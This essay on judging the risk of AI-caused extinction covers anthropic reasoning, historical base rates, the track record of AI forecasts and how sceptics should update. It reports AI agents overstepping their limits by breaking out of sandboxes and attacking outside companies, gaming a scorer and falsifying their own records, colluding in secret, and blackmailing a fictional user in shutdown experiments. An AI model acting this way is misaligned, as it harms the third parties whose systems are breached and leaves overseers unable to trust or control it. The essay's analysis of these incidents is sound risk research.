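In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the figure of 5.5 is the answer to the wrong question. In the example of the thousand planets, we know the danger and work out what survivors will find, but real survivors want to infer the danger from what they have found. Their survival is also evidence of lower danger, because people are more likely to survive where eruptions are rare.

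Suppose, with invented figures, that people look back over eleven periods of equal length and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. As before, people survive one eruption in ten.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 50% | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
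| No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | The low rate, by about 280 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 10% | The high rate, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The low rate, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that, among survivors, a history with one eruption points to a higher rate than the observed one. But they leave out the much stronger evidence in the top row. With both included, the result is exactly the same as for someone who gets one head in eleven coin tosses and asks whether the chance of heads is 50% or one in eleven. Survivors can therefore estimate the rate from their history in the ordinary way.

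Thomas also explains why the shadow seems convincing. Suppose Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, so it catches only large fish. She can't learn from her catch how many small fish are in the pond. Human history can look like such a net. But if Sarah knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't settle what she should believe about the pond.

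Thomas then imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens life, and studies Earth's history. She could have found that life on Earth had died out. Since it has survived for a long time, she concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why either of them should learn anything about volcanoes from that.

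Not everyone accepts the assumptions behind this. In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Alexander asked whether Thomas was just applying the self-indication assumption, the disputed principle that a person's own existence is evidence that many observers exist. Thomas's paper relies on a more modest rule, that people who know the chance of an event should normally have that much confidence in it, though he expects some readers to dispute how he applies it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, had already made a similar case, and the economist who posts as trammell thinks defending the anthropic shadow would require a principle nobody has argued for.

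Thomas seems to be right, since the mushroom eater's reasoning is sound and nobody has shown why humanity's should differ. The dispute also matters less than it might, because even Turchin (2022), who defends the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years.

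### Old dangers and new ones

If Thomas is right, a sceptic can use humanity's long survival as evidence that the risk of extinction is low, and for natural dangers this evidence is very strong. Our species is about 200,000 years old. If the chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 each year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving this long. This assumes that the danger has stayed roughly constant, which is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes.

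Inferring a low risk of extinction from humanity's long survival is not reasonable for a technology that didn't exist for nearly all of that time. Ćirković and colleagues agree with Thomas's side that deep history is generally little help in judging man-made hazards. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If these had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now, so its survival only roughly halves the odds that the danger is that large. AI agents that can break into companies are much newer, and one year without extinction would reduce the odds of even a 10% yearly danger by only a tenth. Most of the warnings are about superhuman AI, which doesn't exist yet, so there is no record of surviving it.

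A sceptic can also argue that no earlier invention has wiped people out. This changes the reference class from years to inventions, which changes the estimated risk of extinction.

### What to count

For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All eleven were wars, famines or epidemics. For events that kill at least 10%, he puts the rate at 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance in the next 25 years. The number of recorded events jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records, so the counts for earlier periods are likely too low.

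In his data, events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. If this pattern held for events that kill everyone, there would be one extinction every 5,000 years, or forty since our species appeared. Unless the danger has risen sharply in recent centuries, the pattern must therefore break down somewhere between events that kill 10% of people and events that kill everyone, evidently because the last few people are much harder to kill than the first tenth.

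Steinhardt also asks what the causes of past catastrophes have in common. He doesn't think new technology by itself makes catastrophes more frequent, since none of the many past inventions has directly caused one on this scale. He worries more about things that copy themselves, as germs do, or that coordinate to seek resources and power, as armies do. AI systems can copy themselves and learn to coordinate. That is a reason to look more closely at AI, but computer worms also copy themselves, and none has come close to killing 1% of humanity.

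Steinhardt's other reference class is the extinction of animals. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans helped wipe out most large mammals outside Africa partly because they could always eat something else. By this comparison, an AI that needs people to run its power stations is much less dangerous than one that doesn't.

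In May 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff combined many such classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to calculate a prior probability that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The figures below are his estimates for the first fifty years of such AI.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
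| Deaths extrapolated from past AI accidents | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | About 0% | 59% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species wiped out after a more capable species arrived | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

He found that the prior lies anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Known extinction threats pull it towards the bottom of that range, and the arrival of more capable species towards the top. He gave the most weight to the class of species, then to known threats, and much less to the others.

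The method of averaging changed the prior by a factor of more than 100. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, which treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad, is about 0.1%. His classes give a prior of about 4% with the ordinary average and about 0.03% with the geometric mean.

The choice of reference class is just as flexible. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only case of a more intelligent species arriving, the extinction rate is 50%. If all eight species of great ape count, and the other seven wiped out nothing, it is about 6%. If all 450 or so species of primate count, it is 0.1%. Gorillas seem a poor model for a machine cleverer than any human, which favours the higher figures. But people can design the machine, whereas mammoths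 had no influence over what humans were like, and this favours the lower figures.

Counting inventions has the same problem. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior for an unknown rate. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the next one has a 1/(2n + 2) chance of causing human extinction. His figures correspond to 1 in 20 for nine broad categories of invention, or 1 in 164 for 81 separate inventions. Because nobody has observed a human extinction, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and he treats it more as an upper limit.

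Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers to adjust the results in light of other evidence. He also estimated that a superhuman AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans. That is much higher than his prior for extinction, although an AI could control resources without harming anyone. All these priors date from 2023 and don't reflect what AI systems have done since.

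### Whether it is presumptuous to think one's own time is special

Some sceptics think they can avoid choosing among such classes, because they find any prediction of an imminent turning point in history suspicious in itself. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer assumed that humanity will last 300,000 years and that one person sees at most 100 of them. He concluded that the most important period in history is very unlikely to fall within anyone's own lifetime. He put the chance at 0.33%, though 100 years is 0.033% of 300,000. He also says that people overrate their own time because they overrate themselves. Believers in an imminent transformation point to rapid technological growth, but deBoer answers that growth slowed around 1970 and that the iPhone matters far less than plumbing or electricity did.

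Alexander, whom deBoer had criticised, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the calculation works only for events that are equally likely in every year, such as asteroid strikes. The likelihood of some events depends on how many people are alive, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Other events depend on technical progress, much of which is recent. Alexander estimates a 15% chance that the greatest technical advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. Because there have already been two very large changes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he estimates about a 30% chance of another on that scale within a lifetime. He is much less sure about extinction, for which he tentatively suggests 7%.

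Alexander is right that years are the wrong unit for man-made dangers. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Nobody in the Stone Age could have come as close. But his numbers are loose. He estimated some of the figures for progress by eye from a graph. The 7% measures how surprised people should be to find themselves in the last generation, which, as he admits, is not the same as the chance that they are.

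Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether our time is especially influential. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that this is very unlikely. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and criticised both of his main arguments.

The assumption that we are nothing special can also lead to the opposite conclusion. About 110 billion people have been born so far. We would be unusual if humanity survived to produce many trillions more, because we would be among the very first, but ordinary if it died out soon. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument, and *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of it to put the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines the related argument that we are unlikely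 to be among the most important people who will ever live, so we should be more confident that humanity will end soon, though he doesn't think anyone is forced to accept it. A sceptic who relies on deBoer's principle has to explain why it supports reassurance rather than doom.

DeBoer allows that a special time is possible, but says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Getting from a prior of 1 in 3,000 to an even chance takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, and people find evidence that strong every day. Alexander points out that a baby has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being born in Los Angeles, yet seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward would be enough to establish that the baby was born there.

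### From a prior to a judgement

Nobody has seen evidence for AI extinction comparable to the Hollywood sign. Going from a 1 in 6 chance of extinction, the top of Freitas-Groff's range, to 99% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 500. In the earlier example, the blackmail and cheating that Yudkowsky and Soares cite multiplied the odds by only 1.5.

Near-certainty that AI is safe needs a similar defence. To lower the estimate from 1 in 10,000, the bottom of the range, to 1 in a million, a sceptic needs evidence that is about 100 times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't. Humanity's past survival can't be that evidence, because the prior already includes it. The lack of a good base rate can't be either, since treating it as evidence of safety would repeat the safe uncertainty fallacy.

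Most people's estimates fall between these extremes, where history is little help. Whether superhuman AI is more like an asteroid or the arrival of humans depends on whether it would have its own aims and could manage without people. We can learn that only by studying AI.

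## How predictions about AI have fared

People have been predicting what AI will do since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. The prediction that AI systems would act against their makers' wishes has partly come true. Warnings that a particular system would do serious harm have a weaker record, and hardly anyone has predicted human extinction by a date that has already passed.

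### How capable AI has become

For the first few decades, the sceptics' predictions were more accurate. The scientists who planned the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were badly overestimating their progress. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, conclude that Dreyfus turned out to be right, even though the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard. They also think that predicted dates for human-level AI are not very informative, because experts' dates vary as widely as everyone else's.

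In one study, nine volunteers checked the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. They judged a prediction true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned himself found a success rate of 86% or more, so forecasters' own accounts of their records deserve some suspicion.

Early disappointments gave AI a lasting reputation for hype. But Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the boldest predictions of human-level machines mostly date from before 1973, and that experts then became more cautious. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to 2023 and judged them about right overall, although according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the language models of 2022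 and 2023 surprised most experts.

A better test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in such tournaments) and experts on the threats. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

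| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

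Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. But the four mistakes are hardly independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four forecasts wrong.

The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed far less than either group predicted, and the superforecasters were again closer. They expected less change than the experts did on both climate technology and AI, which helped them on the first and hurt them on the second. This looks more like a general bias towards expecting little change than a special understanding of either subject. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

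The institute also compared people's forecasts with a rule of predicting that nothing would change, which is close to Alexander's rock. Individual forecasters failed to beat the rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But the rule would have missed all four AI results in the table, so a method can score well on average and still do badly on AI.

Forecasters who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly, with all the correlations close to zero. Neither sceptics nor people worried about extinction can therefore use these results to argue that better forecasters share their view.

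Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and expects it to advance quickly, scored more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

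Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was bolder than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

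The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that something like this would happen soon, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". LeCun had made a similar mistake in January 2022, when he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models could answer questions about this within about a year.

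Todd's conclusion needs some qualification because he covers a period in which progress sped up, and anyone who extends an older, slower trend into such a period will predict too little progress on nearly everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reaches a milder conclusion about a different group of forecasters. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. They were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

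Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

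These forecasts may be too slow as well. The panel predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and experts 3.4. Before the survey had closed, in May, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The scenario *AI 2027*, whose dates Landau-Taylor criticised, has also proved one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, and its creators say in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that they have moved their own expected dates slightly earlier.

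### Whether AI does what its makers want

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made one of the earliest detailed predictions that AI would misbehave. He argued that a robot whose only goal was to play good chess would, unless its designers took special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without caring who got hurt. It would do this without malice, because a robot that keeps running and has more computing power will win more games. He called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted".

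Stuart Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI with a harmless goal could develop such drives, which they regard as almost certainly true. The strong claim is that such an AI very probably would develop them. They point out that many people turn down power and make little effort to improve themselves, so intelligence alone doesn't seem to produce the drives. When they wrote this in 2014, no AI system was capable enough to test either claim.

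The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 provided a test of predictions about AI. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises in exploiting software flaws, and had unintentionally made many of the exercises impossible to solve by the permitted method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

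The agents mainly tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answers to their exercises but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators read contained small falsifications. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' written reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer rather than people, although people would have relied on the same records.

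LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked. They did pursue OpenAI's goal of passing the exercises, but their instructions allowed only one method for each exercise, and they discussed this rule at length while trying to get round it. They also recognised that attacking another company was unethical and outside the exercise. Arthur Samuel had answered Wiener in 1960 that a machine puts out only what people have put in, but OpenAI had given the agents only the goal, not the plan for this attack.

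The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse most of it. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the investigators admit they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they say it removed almost nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own account the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still hadn't disclosed some things.

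Anthropic's models broke into real systems as well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, all during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

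Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. In July Anthropic accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then reran the model from various points in the record with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might be doing harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what it wrote. It attributes the four incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

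A search of 481 million records found no other incident as serious. This is only weak reassurance, because the models seldom met such circumstances. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a separate British government test, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

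Omohundro's prediction fits some of this well and some of it badly.

| Omohundro's prediction | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into other machines | Yes | Yes |
| Acquires resources | Yes: took control of an internal OpenAI system | Yes: Mythos 5 tried to get hold of money |
| Resists being turned off | Not among the main findings; some agents ended their own runs to help others | No; some models tried to stop the task |
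| Copies itself | Not among the main findings | No, in the three cases that Anthropic reported first |

The agents broke into machines and acquired resources because this helped them with their task. Nobody found them trying to survive beyond it. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between models, and no goal beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents, however, cooperated on a huge scale and tried to hide their actions from the scorer. Researchers have also staged experiments to see whether models would try to avoid being shut down, and some did, sometimes by blackmailing a fictional user. Anthropic, which ran some of these experiments, stresses that they are not real-world incidents.

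Many of OpenAI's agents also risked failing their own exercises to find out something useful to the others, which made the attack bigger. Omohundro's theory gives no reason to expect this, because his chess robot cares only about its own chess. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. If so, training can produce habits that a theory of pure goal-seeking wouldn't predict.

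Mowshowitz called the Hugging Face hack "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has studied the danger for years, yet in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she lists five things that she got wrong beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers, and she had not expected the scale, the messages, the sacrifices for other agents or the work on falsifying records. Her reaction suggests that Mowshowitz gave the predictors too much credit, since they had predicted the general kind of behaviour long before, but not what it would look like.

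Cotra has made a new testable prediction that, by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That figure is her impression of how severe the behaviour was, not a probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring it.

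### Warnings that AI would do serious harm

Sceptics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI held back the full version for fear that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation, and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The model did little harm, so the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. But the warning was much milder than people remember. It was about misuse such as spam and fake news, not a global catastrophe, and OpenAI had called the delay an experiment.

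In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance.

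This is real evidence against the warning, since a tool that turned beginners into competent biologists would have produced a very different result. But it doesn't refute the warning, because so few people in either group finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also tested beginners rather than trained biologists, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. Amodei's warning remains unproven, and no such attack is known now that his two to three years are over. But he predicted that AI could make attacks possible, and people may have that ability without using it.

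A more recent warning was at least partly right. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations could use it, so that they could secure their own software first. Many people suspected that this was advertising. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Because Anthropic restricted the model, the lack of a disaster that spring doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated. To judge that, as with Y2K, one would need to know what happened where nobody took precautions.

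One of Hinton's own predictions failed, though it was about jobs, not catastrophe. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still employ radiologists, who now often use AI. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton admits the mistake. The mistake is a reason to trust his timelines less, and it lends some support to Huang's complaint about his record. But Huang went too far in saying that all Hinton's predictions have been wrong, since Hinton insisted for decades that neural networks would work when most of the field had given up on them.

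In his mistaken prediction about radiologists, Hinton moved too quickly from what software could do to how it would change the world, where hospitals, laws and habits slow things down. Forecasters who expected AI to have had little effect on employment by now avoided this mistake. Someone who expects extinction soon after very capable AI arrives may be repeating it, unless they can explain why nothing would slow the AI down.

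### Who cried wolf, and by when

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said at a conference in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He explained that companies keep releasing systems and none of them has ended the world. To test this charge, one has to find people who predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has passed.

The best-known warnings give no date for a catastrophe. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky predicted in Time what would happen if somebody built superhuman AI, but not when somebody would build it.

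In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end human life on Earth by the start of 2030. Caplan paid him in advance, because Yudkowsky would not be able to collect if he won.

| Who | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, early prediction | Nanotechnology destroys humanity | By 2010 |
| Yudkowsky, bet with Caplan | AI ends human life on Earth | By 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, the darker of its two endings | AI kills nearly everyone | 2030 |
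| Coxon, 2026 | Humanity might be gone | By 2031 |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI becomes smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 |
| Median expert on the institute's panel, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes | 2050 |

Only the first date has passed, and that prediction was about nanotechnology. The last two rows show when people expect the kind of AI that might cause a catastrophe, but they don't predict one. So if "crying wolf" means that prominent people keep naming dates for an AI catastrophe and the dates keep passing, the charge is mostly false. Yudkowsky is the exception, but only if one counts all his predictions of doom together.

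This does little to vindicate the warnings, however, because a warning without a date can't be proved wrong. Roose also had a point about the systems themselves. The people who wanted to stop at GPT-4 evidently thought that somewhat stronger models might be very dangerous, and companies have since released many such models without a catastrophe. The letter called for a precaution and did not predict a disaster, and it can be reasonable to want precautions against a danger you consider unlikely. But if campaigners demand a halt before every new generation of AI and each one proves manageable, the public will be right to trust their sense of timing less.

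How much the absence of a catastrophe so far counts against someone who warned of one depends on when they expected it. Suppose three people at the start of 2023 each gave a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe. The first was sure that, if it came, it would come before 2026. It did not, so that person's 10% should fall to zero. The second thought it equally likely to come in any year from 2023 to 2030. About half of that time has passed, so the absence of a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of about one half, and the 10% falls to about 5%. The third expected nothing before 2028, so has no reason to change the figure yet.

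Hinton is closest to the third person. He and LeCun disagree about almost everything to do with extinction, but neither expected it by 2026, so we can't use its absence to judge which of them is right. We will learn more in the next few years about people who gave earlier dates. If extinction hasn't happened by 2031, Yudkowsky will have lost his bet, and anyone who thought it was likely by then will have been badly wrong. Hinton's range for the arrival of smarter-than-human AI won't end for another 12 years after that.

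## How a sceptic should update when a dismissed prediction gains support

In 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' computers, much as people worried about AI had said they might. A sceptic who had dismissed those warnings can't reasonably ignore this, but it doesn't show that the sceptic was wrong about extinction. How far the sceptic should change their mind depends mainly on how likely they had thought such break-ins were if no catastrophe was coming.

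### One incident, three sceptics

Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance, or odds of 2 to 98. The sceptic thinks that if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 90% chance that AI agents will break into outside systems first. If no catastrophe is coming, the chance of break-ins is 30%, because careless engineering could also lead to them. Break-ins are therefore three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so when they happen, the odds triple to 6 to 98, or about 6%.

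Another sceptic also starts at 2% but believes that machines do only what people tell them, and so puts the chance of break-ins at 3% if no catastrophe is coming. The likelihood ratio is now 30, and the estimate rises from 2% to about 38%. A third sceptic, who agrees with LeCun that badly built sandboxes will leak, gives break-ins a 90% chance whether or not a catastrophe is coming and so has no reason to update.

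| Chance of break-ins if no catastrophe is coming | Estimate after break-ins | Estimate if there had been none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 38% | 0.2% |

These figures are invented, but the last column follows from the others. Before the event, the sceptic in the middle row should have given break-ins a 31% chance overall. A 31% chance of moving to about 6% and a 69% chance of moving to 0.3% average to 2%, where the sceptic started. The average must always equal the present estimate, because if it were higher, the sceptic would already have reason to be more worried. So anyone who would become more worried on seeing break-ins must become less worried if break-ins had a real chance to happen and didn't.

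People can still predict which way their own beliefs will probably move, as the forum post *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains. A small, very likely change one way can balance a large, unlikely change the other way. The sceptic in the bottom row should have been 95% sure of becoming more sceptical, with a 5% chance of jumping to 38%. A debunker can therefore spend years growing more confident as scares come to nothing, and still be right to change their mind a great deal in one day.

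The calculation is valid only if the sceptic uses the figure they would have given beforehand. Once something has happened, people tend to feel that they expected it all along, so a sceptic who belongs in the bottom row could wrongly use the top row and stay at 2%. Someone who never wrote a figure down can at least look up what they said at the time.

### Further incidents and other links in the chain

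It would be a mistake for the sceptic in the middle row to triple the odds for every break-in, which would bring the estimate to 62% after four. After the first break-in, the sceptic knows that present agents sometimes do this when someone has set them a hacking exercise and the sandbox leaks, so another is likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If the sceptic gives a second break-in a 95% chance when a catastrophe is coming and an 85% chance when it isn't, the second break-in raises the estimate only from 6% to about 6.4%.

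The four incidents that Anthropic described all involved its own models and happened during tests of hacking ability. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face worked together, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. A break-in by an agent doing ordinary office work, or one that followed a supposed fix, would be more informative, because the earlier incidents give less reason to expect either.

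How far a sceptic should update also depends on which part of the prediction they doubted. Suppose Ann gives a 4% chance that advanced AI will act seriously against its makers' wishes, and a 50% chance that this would lead to catastrophe. Ben gives 50% to the misbehaviour and 4% to catastrophe if it happens. Both therefore put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2%. If new evidence convinced them that AI will misbehave, Ann would have to raise her estimate to 50%, but Ben would raise his only to 4%. The break-ins of 2026 are weaker evidence than that, since an agent that cheats in an exercise might never try to escape human control for good.

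A sceptic who wants to know whether they are more like Ann or Ben has to break their own view into its premises. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this with debates about AI on a popular podcast, sorting premises into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. An incident can change someone's premises about facts without changing their premises about causes.

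### What two opposed groups said would move them

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI in April and May 2023 and asked them what would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the institute's earlier tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

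The participants had eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

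The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. But the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

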